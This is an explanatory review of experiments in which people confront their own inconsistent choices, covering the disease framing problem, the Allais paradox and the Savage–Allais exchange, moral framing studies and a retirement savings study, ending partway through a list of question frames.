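# How people resolve their own inconsistent choices when shown them

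## Conflicting choices and how experiments confront people with them

People often choose differently between the same options when the options are described differently, and they often make pairs of choices that break a rule they say they accept. Psychologists and economists have recorded both patterns many times, but fewer experiments have examined what people do about them. These experiments confront people by showing them that their answers conflict with each other or with a rule, then let them answer again. In the reconciliation that follows, people may change a choice, give up the rule, do both, or leave the conflict as it is.

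Much economic theory and policy rests on a guess about how people would respond if shown their own inconsistent choices. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky wrote that people normally correct an inconsistency once they notice it, but that in many situations they have no chance to notice it. Advocates of "nudging", who want to change how choices are presented so that people choose better, later made a similar assumption. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) point out in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* that nudgers aim to reduce what people would themselves call errors, which supposes that people would call them errors. How people respond to their own inconsistencies also matters wherever someone tries to learn what people want by asking them, including in proposals to have AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.

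### One choice under two descriptions

The standard example of a conflict between descriptions is the disease problem in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked 152 people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease outbreak expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people. The other had a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody. In this group, 72 per cent took the sure programme, according to Grüne-Yanoff's *Framing* (2016), which gives the full wording and results. A separate group of 155 people read the same story and chose between a programme under which 400 people would die and a gamble with a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that 600 would. Only 22 per cent of them took the sure programme.

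If 200 of the 600 live, 400 die, so the sure programme is the same in both versions, and so is the gamble. The sure programme and the gamble each save 200 lives on average. Each wording is a frame, one of several descriptions of the same options and outcomes. Description invariance is the requirement that a choice stay the same when only the frame changes. Tversky and Kahneman considered it basic to rational choice. They compared its failure to a change in visual perspective. A new frame can reverse which of two options looks better, just as moving can reverse which of two objects looks larger. Grüne-Yanoff notes that standard models of rational choice include description invariance both as a prediction about behaviour and as a standard for it.

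Each person in this experiment saw only one version, so no one gave contradictory answers. If the two groups were alike, though, at most 22 per cent of people would choose the sure programme under both wordings. That leaves at least 50 per cent (72 minus 22, sampling error aside) who would choose it under "saved" but not under "die". The experiment cannot identify those people. To confront someone with a contradiction, a researcher needs both answers from the same person. Asking for both changes the test, because a person who sees both versions may notice the connection and adjust the second answer before the researcher points out any conflict.

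Whether the two versions are equivalent also depends on how people read them. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, and a reader who takes it to mean *at least* 200 will see a better programme than the one in the "die" version. People are told to treat the estimates as exact, which discourages that reading but doesn't rule it out. The effect itself is not in much doubt. A 1998 meta-analysis by Anton Kühberger, which Grüne-Yanoff cites, drew 230 effect sizes from 136 research reports and on the whole confirmed it, though Kühberger thought the experiments too different from one another to speak of a single framing effect.

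### Two choices and a rule that connects them

Other experiments use two different problems and a rule that links the answer in one to the answer in the other. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the most famous pair in 1952 as an argument against expected utility theory. Under that theory, a rational person can assign a number (a utility) to each outcome, multiply it by the outcome's probability, add up the results for each option and choose the option with the highest total.

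Allais set his prizes at 100 million and 500 million francs. The American statistician Leonard Savage, who became his chief opponent, restated them as $500,000 and $2,500,000. With prizes of $1 million and $5 million, which keep the same probabilities and the same ratio, the problems are these:

- **First problem.** The safe option pays $1 million for certain. The risky option pays $5 million with a probability of 10 per cent, $1 million with a probability of 89 per cent, and nothing with a probability of 1 per cent.
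- **Second problem.** The safe option (safe only by comparison) pays $1 million with a probability of 11 per cent and otherwise nothing. The risky option pays $5 million with a probability of 10 per cent and otherwise nothing.

Many people take the safe option in the first problem and the risky one in the second, which is known as the Allais pattern. In the first problem they can have a fortune for certain, so even a small risk of winning nothing seems not worth taking. In the second, the chances of winning are nearly equal, 11 per cent against 10, so the larger prize looks better. *The Allais paradox* (Mongin, 2019) reviews five experiments from 1968 to 1979 in which between 27 and 61 per cent of participants gave answers that violate expected utility, with most of the figures at 42 per cent or below. People who violate it seldom show the reverse pattern.

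The problem becomes clear if we imagine a lottery with 100 numbered tickets, one of which wins, and assign prizes to the tickets as follows.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First problem, safe option | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First problem, risky option | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second problem, safe option | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
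| Second problem, risky option | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

The last column covers 89 tickets, which pay $1 million under either option in the first problem and nothing under either option in the second. They therefore give no reason to prefer one option over the other in either problem. Without them, both problems offer the same choice between $1 million on all eleven remaining tickets and $5 million on ten of them with nothing on the other. Someone who prefers the certain million in that choice should take the safe option in both problems, and someone who prefers ten chances in eleven of $5 million should take the risky option in both, so the Allais pattern fits neither preference.

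The rule at work is the sure-thing principle, under which an outcome that two options share in some event should not affect the choice between them. Savage introduced it with a businessman who is deciding whether to buy property shortly before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and he would also buy if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy without waiting for the result. Savage used the name only for this informal idea and called the exact version in his theory P2, but other writers often call both the sure-thing principle.

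Independence is the counterpart of the sure-thing principle for lotteries with known probabilities. If two lotteries, *p* and *q*, are each mixed in the same proportion with a third lottery, *r*, a person should weakly prefer the mixture containing *p* if and only if they weakly prefer *p* to *q*, whatever *r* is. In Allais's problems, *p* is $1 million for certain and *q* is a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Each option gives *p* or *q* a weight of 11 per cent and *r* a weight of 89 per cent, where *r* is $1 million in the first problem and nothing in the second.

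One can reach the same contradiction without tickets. Write *u* for utility. A person who prefers the safe option in the first problem must have

*u*($1m) > 0.10 *u*($5m) + 0.89 *u*($1m) + 0.01 *u*($0),

and subtracting 0.89 *u*($1m) from both sides leaves

0.11 *u*($1m) > 0.10 *u*($5m) + 0.01 *u*($0).

Preferring the risky option in the second problem gives the reverse inequality after a similar subtraction, so no assignment of utilities can satisfy both. A cautious person can still be consistent by turning down both risky options, even though those options pay more on average ($1.39 million against $1 million, and $500,000 against $110,000).

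In 1972 Ole Hagen objected that the ticket table adds something to the algebra. Allais stated probabilities and no tickets. One could just as well put the $5 million of the second problem's risky option on tickets 91–100 and leave the other three rows alone. The probabilities would stay the same, but the second problem's options would now share an outcome only on tickets 12–90. Striking those out leaves $1 million on tickets 1–11 against $5 million on tickets 91–100, which no longer matches the first problem. Mongin, who sets out the objection, thinks that Savage picked the convenient arrangement, whether by design or not. For a person who cares only about the probability of each prize, the arrangement of tickets makes no difference and the algebra is enough. But the table is itself a frame that makes the shared outcomes hard to miss. Even so, Tversky and Kahneman tested a variant of the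 problems in 1992 that, like the table, tied prizes to events, and still found a significant rate of violations.

### Savage changes an answer and Allais keeps his

In May 1952 the French research agency CNRS held a conference in Paris on decisions under risk, where Savage presented an early version of his theory. During a lunch break Allais put his hypothetical choices to Savage. The conference proceedings do not mention the incident, and historians are not certain which problems Allais used that day. But Savage wrote in his book that when he first saw the pair of problems, he chose the safe option in the first and the risky option in the second, which violated his own axiom.

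Savage would not have been troubled that ordinary people violated his theory. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) concedes that many of the theory's factual predictions are easily seen to be false, but holds that it may still have value as a normative theory, that is, as a guide to how one ought to choose. Most of the other participants in Paris took the same view, and Allais agreed with them that people violate the theory. He disagreed with them about whether a *rational* person should obey it, and Savage's own considered answers were some evidence on that question. Savage accepted this, writing that a person who has tentatively adopted a normative theory must study the cases where it seems to lead him astray, and decide in each by reflection whether to keep his first impression or accept what the theory implies.

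Dietrich and colleagues go through Savage's reflection line by line. Savage drew up the ticket table and saw that if one of tickets 12 to 100 came up, his choice would make no difference in either problem. He then turned to tickets 1 to 11, where the two problems are exactly parallel, and asked himself whether he would trade an outright gift of $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000. He consulted what he called his purely personal taste and found that he preferred the gift, which meant he should take the safe option both times. He kept his first answer, reversed his second, and wrote, "I have corrected an error". He admitted that he still felt drawn to the original pair.

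Allais thought that there was no error to correct, for two reasons that Mongin reconstructs from his papers. First, a very prudent person may reasonably give special weight to certainty, which only one of the four options offers, and still go for the larger prize when neither option is certain. Second, Allais denied that one may evaluate the chances in a lottery piece by piece, as Savage did when he set 89 tickets aside. He thought that eleven chances of a fortune mean something different when the other 89 chances bring the same fortune than when they bring nothing. If he is right, the column that Savage covered up is relevant to the choice. In a passage quoted in Szpiro's *A Million for Sure*, Allais wrote that so many people accept the axiom because they do not see all its implications, some of which may be quite irrational in certain psychological situations.

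Allais and Savage continued their argument by post. Savage's papers at Yale contain eight letters from Allais, the last from December 1952, and a long letter that Savage sent in March 1953. According to Heukelom (2014), in *A history of the Allais paradox*, Savage's letter more or less closed the discussion without agreement. Both men understood the probabilities and knew the other's case in detail, yet Savage gave up a choice to keep the rule, while Allais rejected the rule. They were hardly typical, and psychologists later put arguments like theirs to ordinary participants to find out whether most people would change their choices or reject the rule.

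In 2010 the decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa proposed a definition of rationality that depends on the person. He called behaviour rational for a person if she does not want to change it after someone has confronted her with an analysis of it. By this test the Allais pattern was irrational for Savage and rational for Allais. The definition also gives theorists an alternative to revising their theories to fit the data. They can explain the classical theory to people, and if people then want to follow it, the theory has succeeded as a norm.

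Dietrich and colleagues observe that the definition's phrase "wish to change" could mean that the person revises her choice, or only that she wishes she had chosen otherwise. They also read "the analysis" as the one classical decision theory provides, in which case she hears only one side. A person who would give up her choice after hearing Savage's argument might have kept it if she had also heard Allais's.

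### The steps of a confrontation

Experiments follow the pattern of the Paris lunch. Participants first answer the problems without any hint that they are connected. The researcher then confronts them, at minimum by showing them their own two answers side by side. Researchers may also state the rule that the answers break, present a written argument for one answer or for each, or have an interviewer ask the person to explain. Finally, participants answer again or say whether they want to change anything. Some researchers also ask people whether they accept the rule, either before or after they make their choices.

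In the disease problem, the rule is description invariance, and the conflicting answers are the sure programme under one wording and the gamble under the other. In Allais's problems, the rule is the sure-thing principle or independence. In both cases, it helps to separate what people do with their choices from what they think of the rule.

| Choices after the confrontation | View of the rule | What it suggests |
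|---|---|---|
| Changes one, so that the pair fits the rule | Accepts it | The violation was a mistake by the person's own standard (Savage) |
| Keeps both | Rejects it | The violation is intentional (Allais) |
| Keeps both | Accepts it | The conflict stands |
| Changes one, so that the pair fits the rule | Rejects it | Hard to say: perhaps a new taste, perhaps a wish to please |

A person can also change both answers, which produces the reverse of the Allais pattern and breaks the rule again. People whose answers were initially consistent may change one after reading an argument such as Allais's and become inconsistent. An experiment that confronts only the violators will miss these cases and tend to overstate how strongly people are drawn to the rule.

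The readings in the table are less clear-cut in practice. A person who keeps both answers may have thought hard about them or may not have bothered, and under Gilboa's definition someone who didn't bother is as rational as Allais. Mongin suggests giving people new problems governed by the same rule after the reflective stage, and counting them as rational if their final choices agree with the rules they endorsed, whether or not those rules are the classical ones. This is a partial remedy, since someone who applies one rule to new problems has at least done some thinking. It helps less with demand effects, in which people change an answer because they sense which one the experimenter wants. These can occur even when the experimenter means only to clarify.

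### Which of the two answers was wrong

When a person gives the Allais answers, sees the ticket table and changes one answer to become consistent, the change does not show that she has found her real preference or that the answer she gave up was the mistake. The sure-thing principle constrains only the pair of answers, and either two safe choices or two risky ones satisfy it. Savage reversed his second answer because, with eleven tickets in front of him, he preferred the certain prize. Another reader of the same table could prefer ten chances in eleven of $5 million, reverse the first answer instead, and be just as consistent.

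Dietrich and colleagues make the point with a simpler case, in which someone chooses *x* over *y*, *y* over *z*, and *z* over *x*. If preferences ought to run in a consistent order, at least one of these choices must be given up, but the cycle alone doesn't show which. To know that, one would need to find a fault in how the person arrived at a particular choice, such as a misreading of an option. They find no such fault in Savage's case. The original problems stated every prize and probability, and nothing in his account suggests that he misread them. Dietrich and colleagues trace his verdict to his approval of the ticket table as the right way to look at the problem, which itself needs a defence.

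Savage gave an everyday parallel. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio for another $93.85, which seems trivial next to the price of the car. Then he reflects that if he already owned the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio, and he realises, according to Savage, that he has made an error. But the same reflection could equally lead him to conclude that he is too stingy about small purchases, buy the radio, and resolve to be more generous with himself in future.

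The disease problem leaves the same gap. Someone who chose the sure programme under "saved" and the gamble under "die" can satisfy description invariance by choosing the sure programme both times or the gamble both times, and invariance gives no reason to prefer either. Perhaps the word "saved" made her too cautious, or the word "die" made her reckless. Researchers therefore need to record both how many people become consistent and which answer they give up. They also need to check whether people would give up the same answer if the confrontation presented the two descriptions, or the two problems, in a different order or form.

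## Showing people both descriptions of the same choice

The mildest way to confront people with an inconsistency is to show them both descriptions of a choice, without an argument or a rule. Researchers present the descriptions either together on a page or some time apart and record what each person does. In most studies, this removes only part of the conflict between people's answers, which suggests that not having seen the second description is only part of the reason people contradict themselves. Many of these studies also didn't let people change their first answer, so they provide limited evidence about which answer people would keep.

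### Do people agree that the versions are the same?

Calling a result a "framing effect" assumes that people would regard the two versions of a problem as equivalent if they saw them together. Frisch (1989), in *True and Pseudo Framing Effects*, tested that assumption with 31 psychology undergraduates. The students first answered 18 decision problems on a computer. These formed nine pairs, each giving two versions of a situation, and the two versions never appeared consecutively. Frisch then showed the students both versions of each pair together and asked whether the two situations should be treated the same way or differently.

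One pair was the disease problem. In another, a petrol station charges 90 cents a gallon for cash and 95 cents on a credit card, and calls the difference either a card surcharge or a cash discount. Other pairs changed more than the wording. Students said how much they would pay for a cold beer on a hot beach if a friend fetched it from a fancy hotel or from a run-down grocery. They also estimated how often they would play tennis over the next six months with a painful elbow if they had, or had not, paid $300 to join a club.

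Frisch called it a "true framing effect" when people treat two versions of a choice differently but agree, on comparing them, that they should treat them the same. She called it a "pseudo framing effect" when people treat the versions differently and say that this is right. For each pair, she published the share of students whose answers differed and the share who said the versions deserved different answers. She did not publish the overlap between these groups, but the two shares set limits on it. In the disease problem, 65 per cent answered the versions differently and 10 per cent thought they deserved different answers, so at least 55 per cent answered differently despite thinking they deserved the same answer. The last two columns of the table give the limits for every pair, in per cent.

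| Pair of versions | Answered differently | Said the answers should differ | Answered differently but said they should be the same | Answered differently and defended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease programmes: "saved" or "die" | 65 | 10 | 55–65 | 0–10 |
| Late appetiser: waiter forgot it or kitchen is behind | 80 | 36 | 44–64 | 16–36 |
| Petrol: card surcharge or cash discount | 23 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
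| Wine at dinner: $5 mark-up or $5 corkage fee | 58 | 36 | 22–58 | 0–36 |
| Rich dessert: paid for or free | 39 | 23 | 16–39 | 0–23 |
| Driving to save $5: on a $125 jacket or a $15 calculator | 52 | 43 | 9–52 | 0–43 |
| Tennis elbow: club fee paid or not | 77 | 73 | 4–27 | 50–73 |
| Beer on the beach: from a hotel or a grocery | 55 | 60 | 0–40 | 15–55 |
| Old wine: selling a bottle or buying one | 77 | 80 | 0–20 | 57–77 |

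(Frisch's text gives 90 per cent for the beer and 80 per cent for the tennis in the third column, but only the figures in her table reproduce the averages she reports.)

The second column probably overstates the effect of the wording. Students gave ratings from 1 to 10, or amounts of money, minutes or games of tennis, and a person can move by a point on a ten-point scale for no reason. The petrol pair gives a rough idea of how many do, since 23 per cent of the students answered its two versions differently even though the wording made no reliable difference on average. The sample is also so small that each student counts for about three percentage points.

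Even so, the disease and petrol pairs, the only ones that describe identical facts in two ways, drew the fewest claims that the versions deserve different answers (three students for the disease problem, none for petrol). Every other pair changes something real, such as whose fault a late dish is or whether the student has already paid for the tennis club. Economic theory treats these differences as irrelevant to the choice, but many students disagreed. At least half of the students both expected to play more tennis if they had paid the fee and said that the fee should matter. So students often resisted particular economic rules, such as ignoring money already spent, but almost never resisted description invariance.

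The share of students who said the answers should differ ranged from none to 80 per cent across the pairs, so they were evidently responding to the pairs and not just to any suggestion in the question that different answers were a fault.

Frisch's students did not choose again after giving their verdicts. Most rejected their own inconsistent answers to the disease problem, but it is unknown whether they would have settled on the sure programme or the gamble. Frisch ended by asking which of two conflicting answers reveals a person's true preference. A study can begin to answer this only if it asks people for a final choice, as a later one on retirement savings did.

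### Giving reasons for an answer to one description

A common explanation of framing effects is that people don't think hard enough. If so, asking people to justify their choices should reduce these effects, even if they see only one description. Several psychologists had come to treat this as established, but in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003) considered the evidence very limited and mixed.

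Their first study gave 365 Princeton undergraduates up to seven problems, each in one of its two versions. Half the students only had to choose, and the other half also had to explain their choices briefly. Everyone filled in a questionnaire on "need for cognition", so that the researchers could compare people who enjoy effortful thinking with people who don't.

All seven problems produced framing effects. In the disease problem, 28 per cent took the gamble under the "saved" wording and 68 per cent under the "die" wording. Neither giving reasons nor enjoying thought made the effects reliably smaller. Of 28 tests for interactions among wording, giving reasons and enjoying thought, one was statistically significant, about what chance alone would produce. That result was also in the wrong direction. In a choice between surgery and radiation, the wording affected the students who gave reasons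 but had no reliable effect on those who didn't.

LeBoeuf and Shafir also scored each student on how often their answers matched the predicted effect of the wording. A student unaffected by wording would score 0.50 on average, because the researchers assigned the versions at random. The students averaged 0.63, and their scores had practically no correlation with need for cognition.

Earlier experiments had sometimes found smaller framing effects when people gave reasons. In the one that found this most clearly, participants had to think about a problem for 50 minutes before choosing, and those who gave reasons still showed an 18-point difference between the two wordings of the disease problem. LeBoeuf and Shafir suspect that so long a delay may have distracted people from the original wording. They think more thought fails to remove the effect because people keep thinking within the description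 they were given. A student who reads that 200 people will be saved can give good reasons for saving them without considering the 400 who will die.

### When the second answer follows the first

In their second study, 292 students each answered both versions of the disease problem about 50 minutes apart, with unrelated tasks in between. They also answered both versions of a problem about voting for one of two political candidates, in which the policies stay the same but a different candidate represents the status quo. The researchers changed the names of the programmes and the candidates between versions so that the names would not reveal that the versions were related.

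In the disease problem, 72 per cent of the students chose the same option both times, and in the election problem 62 per cent did. LeBoeuf and Shafir note that a 1993 study by Frisch had found similar proportions for the disease problem. Students who scored high on need for cognition were more consistent than the others, at 79 per cent against 65 in the disease problem and 68 against 56 in the election problem. But the wording influenced the first answers of high scorers as much as those of the others. In the disease problem, 25 per cent of all students who saw the "saved" wording first took the gamble, against 57 per cent of those who saw the "die" wording first. The high scorers were more consistent because they were better at noticing the repetition and sticking to their first answer, which led LeBoeuf and Shafir to call their consistency "an artifact of sorts".

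The published figures allow an estimate of how strongly students held to their first answer. In the disease problem, 28 per cent of students switched options. Three-quarters of them, or about 21 per cent of all students, switched in the direction the wording predicts, and about 7 per cent switched the other way. The gamble was therefore 14 points more popular under "die" than under "saved" across both occasions combined. The gap was 32 points on the first occasion, so if equal numbers of students saw each order, it must have been about minus 4 points on the second.

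The gap would have been 32 points again if the students had entirely forgotten their first answers, and minus 32 if they had all repeated them, because the group reading "die" second had begun with "saved" and chosen more cautiously. The actual gap was close to the middle of that range, so the wording and the students' memory of their first answers affected their choices about equally.

Students could not revise their first answer, so they could become consistent only by choosing the same option again, whether that was the sure programme that "saved" encourages or the gamble that "die" encourages. The researchers randomised the order of the descriptions, and many of the same students would have consistently chosen the opposite option if they had seen the other order. If consistency alone showed what people prefer on reflection, their reflective preferences about 600 lives would depend on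 which questionnaire they happened to receive.

Researchers have usually put time or filler tasks between the two versions because they expected people who spotted the connection to override their answers. Aczel, Szollosi and Bago (2018), in *The Effect of Transparency on Framing Effects in Within-subjects Designs*, ran three experiments and found that the same people showed framing effects even without a delay or filler. They suggest that the test may be a poor measure of coherence, or that the two versions are not really identical. The second suggestion fits the view that a speaker's choice of words gives the listener information.

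A simpler possibility is that many people never see how the two versions are related. *Are within-subjects designs transparent?* (2009) describes experiments in which psychology students received both versions of several classic problems and tried to guess what the researcher hoped to find, which they generally could not do. Members of a professional society for the study of judgment and decision making were also poor at predicting how well the students would do. This evidence is indirect, because guessing a hypothesis is harder than noticing a repetition. But it suggests that showing people both descriptions is a weaker treatment than it seems to a researcher who already knows the answer. A delay between versions weakens it further. LeBoeuf and Shafir cite an experiment by Levin and colleagues in which the versions were a week apart, and people who enjoyed thinking were no more consistent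 than anyone else.

### Putting both descriptions on one page

A researcher can connect the two descriptions for people by stating gains and losses together, or by explaining why one implies the other. Jou, Shanteau and Harris (1996) tried an explanation in *An information processing view of framing effects*. They suspected that people reading the disease problem have no idea why saving 200 people means losing 400. Someone might imagine the deaths as coming later and from other causes, and so not count them as a consequence of the choice.

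They wrote four problems about lives in danger and four about property, and gave them to 320 students. Half read the bare problems, and the other half read versions that explained the limits on what anyone could do. In their disease problem, 600 patients will certainly die without treatment, and there is only enough medicine to cure 200. Dividing it among all 600 gives a one-third chance that everyone survives and a two-thirds chance that the doses are too small to save anyone. Within each half, some students read only about gains and the others only about losses.

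Without the explanation, students took the safe option 64 per cent of the time when the problems were worded as gains and 36 per cent when they were worded as losses. With it, they did so 48 and 46 per cent of the time, a difference well within chance. The researchers asked everyone to give reasons, so giving reasons did not by itself remove the difference for students who read the problems without the explanation, in line with what LeBoeuf and Shafir later found.

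The overall average of about 47 per cent combines two opposite tendencies. Once the gap had closed, students consistently favoured the gamble when lives were at stake and the safe option when property was. Their choices about lives resembled those people usually make when the problem is worded in terms of how many will "die", and their choices about property resembled those usually made when it is worded in terms of gains. The experiment therefore gives some indication of which description prevailed, and this depended on the subject matter. But the students weren't reconciling their own answers, because each answered each problem only once. The longer text also added facts that ruled out the reading on which *at least* 200 people survive and made the gamble a decision to share the medicine equally. A student might choose to share it because that seems fair, rather than from a taste for risk.

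In 1988 the medical researchers McNeil and Pauker, writing with Tversky, tried showing people information from both frames at once, an approach that LeBoeuf and Shafir count among those with some success in avoiding framing effects. An earlier study by McNeil, Pauker, Sox and colleagues (1982) had given different groups data on surgery, which offers better survival in the long run, and radiation therapy, which has the advantage in the short run. Surgery was considerably more attractive when the data gave the probability of living rather than dying. LeBoeuf and Shafir included this pair of descriptions among the seven problems in their first study, where 27 per cent chose radiation when they read survival rates and 51 per cent when they read mortality rates.

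In *Treatment Preferences of Patients and Physicians*, Mazur and Hickam (1990) presented the same treatment data without naming the disease or the treatments, and gave summary figures for one month, one year and five years as both survival and mortality. Patients preferred the option they would be expected to choose if they had seen only the mortality figures, so the survival figures had no visible effect on the direction of their choice.

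Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, suspect that preferences changed in the original study because the mortality data were stated in a misleading way. The data are cumulative, so the count of deaths at five years already includes those in the first month and the first year, which a reader can easily miss. If misreading explains why mortality figures influence patients, those who follow the figures when shown both descriptions may be acting on the same misunderstanding rather than on what they really care about. Mazur and Hickam's result can't distinguish these explanations. It also doesn't show people changing their minds, because it compares patients who saw both descriptions with other patients who saw only one.

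In *The Fourfold Pattern of Risk Attitudes in Choice and Pricing Tasks* (2010), Harbaugh, Krause and Vesterlund let people change their minds, though their experiment varied how it asked about a gamble, not how it described the gamble. Participants priced gambles and also chose between each gamble and a sure amount equal to its average payoff. Their prices and choices should agree, since someone who prices a gamble above its average payoff should prefer the gamble to that amount. The prices followed a pattern familiar from Kahneman and Tversky's work, in which people seek risk when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely, and avoid it when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely. The choices showed no such pattern and were hard to tell apart from random ones.

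The gap remained even when participants could review and change their decisions, so they did not settle on one answer. One reason may be that a price and a choice are harder to compare than two choices, so people who review both may see nothing to correct. Another may be that people who choose almost at random have no firm preference to match their prices to.

### Moral judgments under two wordings

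The disease problem is partly a moral question, since other people's lives depend on the answer. In 1981 the economist Thomas Schelling published an example about taxes in which the moral element is more obvious and the contradiction harder to see. Suppose a poor household pays $2,000 in tax without a child and $1,000 with one, while a rich household pays $20,000 without a child and $18,000 with one. (The amounts are invented for illustration.) Lawmakers can describe the difference as a benefit for having a child, worth $1,000 to the poor and $2,000 to the rich, and it seems wrong to give the rich more. Or they can describe the same taxes as a surcharge for being childless, of $1,000 for the poor and $2,000 for the rich, and then it seems right that the rich pay more.

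Write *T*₀(*y*) for the tax on a childless household with income *y*, and *T*₁(*y*) for the tax on a household with one child. The benefit and the surcharge are the same quantity,

*d*(*y*) = *T*₀(*y*) − *T*₁(*y*).

A larger benefit for the poor than for the rich requires *d*(poor) > *d*(rich), while a smaller surcharge for the poor requires *d*(poor) < *d*(rich). Both demands come from wanting to favour the poor, but no tax schedule can meet both.

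LeBoeuf and Shafir included a version of this problem in their first study, where 173 students said whether the amount per child should be greater for the poor, greater for the rich, or equal. They scored these answers 1, −1 and 0. The average was 0.45 among students who read about a benefit and −0.90 among those who read about a surcharge, by far the strongest effect in the study.

An average of −0.90 is possible only if at least 90 per cent said "smaller", and an average of 0.45 only if at least 45 per cent said "greater". If the two groups were alike, at least 35 per cent of students would therefore have given opposite answers had they read both versions. No student read both, so the data don't show which answer they would have given up. Schelling's problem also makes the choice between the answers unusually hard. In the disease problem, people can at least ask whether saving 200 lives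 for certain is better than a one-third chance of saving 600. In Schelling's problem, the principle people apply supports one answer in one version and the opposite answer in the other, so to choose they would also need a view about how much each kind of household should pay in total.

Few moral problems show effects of that size. McDonald and colleagues (2021) pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that worded moral questions positively or negatively. In the experiments that showed each person only one version, the groups differed by half a standard deviation on average. Adjusting for journals' tendency to publish striking results reduced the difference to 0.22 standard deviations, which is small but reliably above zero.

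Because such averages can't show how many individuals would contradict themselves, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that comparisons between groups are not enough to judge how unreliable moral judgments are. They gave the same people both wordings for four types of moral framing effect, and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. Studies of this kind need a baseline, because a person may answer a moral question differently the second time even if the wording stays the same. Without one, such changes are counted as framing effects, as may have happened in Frisch's ratings. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) took up this problem in a separate study of how stable moral judgments are over time.

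Professional philosophers might be expected to do better, since they practise the relevant skills and many know the classic problems. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant read one problem about a disease that threatens 800 people and one about a nuclear accident that threatens 600. One problem used "saved" and the other "die", in random order.

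The researchers asked half of the participants for considered answers. They made these participants wait 15 seconds after each problem and told them to think about arguments on both sides and about how they might respond to "different ways of describing the case". This group spent a median of 77 seconds on the first of the two problems, compared with 45 seconds for the other half.

On the first problem they read, 79 per cent of the philosophers took the gamble under "die" and 32 per cent under "saved", compared with 83 and 43 per cent of the other academics. Telling people to reflect did not reduce the gap for either group, although the study was large enough to detect quite a small reduction. Familiarity with framing effects, claimed expertise and a stable prior opinion all failed to protect the philosophers from the influence of the problem they read first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman say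 this surprised them, and that they are still inclined to think enough expertise must help.

People's earlier answers again influenced their answers to the second problem. People who read "die" second chose the gamble less often than those who read "die" first, and people who read "saved" second chose it more often than those who read "saved" first. Both groups moved towards the answers that the opposite wording had produced. This counts against explaining the whole effect by the "at least 200" reading, which should have had the same effect in either position because the words were the same.

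However, nobody in this experiment saw two descriptions of the same disaster. The problems differed in their numbers and stories, so a person who chose the sure programme in one and the gamble in the other had not strictly broken description invariance. Participants also had to come up with other descriptions themselves, and 15 seconds is not long for that. The study is therefore good evidence that a general appeal to reflection has little effect, but much weaker evidence about people who have the other description in front of them. It reports the share choosing the gamble in each position, not how many individuals gave matching answers.

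The same participants also judged two versions of the trolley problem, in which one person's death saves five others. In the switch case, someone diverts a runaway boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In the push case, he pushes a hiker into its path. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Here the order of the cases did show which judgment changed when people made the two match, and it was mostly their lenient view of the switch. The switch case averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came after a more troubling case, while the push case averaged 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came second. As a result, 45 per cent of people gave the two acts the same rating if they read the push case first, compared with 24 per cent if they read the switch case first.

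These cases differ in more than wording, so someone may have good reason to judge them differently. The doctrine of double effect holds that it is worse to use a person's death as a means of saving others than to cause it as a side effect, and about 60 per cent of the philosophers endorsed it. Among participants told to reflect, 39 per cent rated the two cases alike, compared with 54 per cent of the others (counting a variant in which a trapdoor replaces the push). Reflection apparently led some of them to distinguish between the cases.

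People can also adjust the rule to suit their judgments. In a 2012 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that philosophers' support for the doctrine of double effect depended on which case they read first. They did not find this again in 2015, but philosophers who had read the push case were less likely than those who had read the trapdoor variant to say that harming someone face to face is morally better than harming from a distance (22 per cent against 32). The cases people happen to read may therefore affect both the judgments a researcher wants them to reconcile and the principles they would use to reconcile them.

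More recently, *Fallible but improvable* (2026) compares three ways of having people reconsider pairs of morally equivalent cases: judging them again one at a time, judging them together, or judging them together after a prompt to assess their own consistency. It finds that repeated evaluation reduces moral inconsistency. The comparison is useful because people who judge the cases one at a time never see their two verdicts side by side. If they become more consistent, the cause could be second thoughts about each case or a better memory of the other one. The researchers direct people's attention to the conflict only in the prompted group.

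## Working through conflicts step by step in a retirement savings study

Few of the studies described so far let people choose again. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (2020), Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball asked 596 Cornell University students about imaginary retirement investments, showed them where their answers conflicted, and let them keep or change each one. They published the study as a working paper in October 2020 and revised it in September 2021, using the same data but a different method of estimating the students' risk aversion.

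Their practical aim was to improve financial advice. Advisers usually judge whether a client is more or less cautious than other people, but an economist who wants to recommend a mix of shares and safe assets needs to measure that caution as a number. Economists normally do this by asking people to choose between lotteries, and the answers depend partly on how the lotteries are described.

### One decision in seven frames

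The students imagined that each amount of money was all they could spend in a year, every year from age 65, with no state pension and no help from family. The researchers built every question from one decision tree, in which an investor chooses at 35 and perhaps again at 50. They used ten sets of amounts, and in one of them the choices were these:

- At 35, option A pays $100,000 a year for certain. Option B is a risky portfolio with an even chance of doing badly or well.
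- If B does badly, the investor chooses at 50 between C, which pays $72,000 for certain, and D, which pays $52,000 or $108,000 with equal probability.
- If B does well, the choice at 50 is between E, which pays $150,000 for certain, and F, which pays $108,000 or $225,000 with equal probability.

That allows five complete plans: A, BCE, BCF, BDE and BDF. (BDE means taking B, then D after a bad result or E after a good one.) The students met these choices in seven frames:

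1. One choice at age 50, such as E or F, with the rest of the tree missing.
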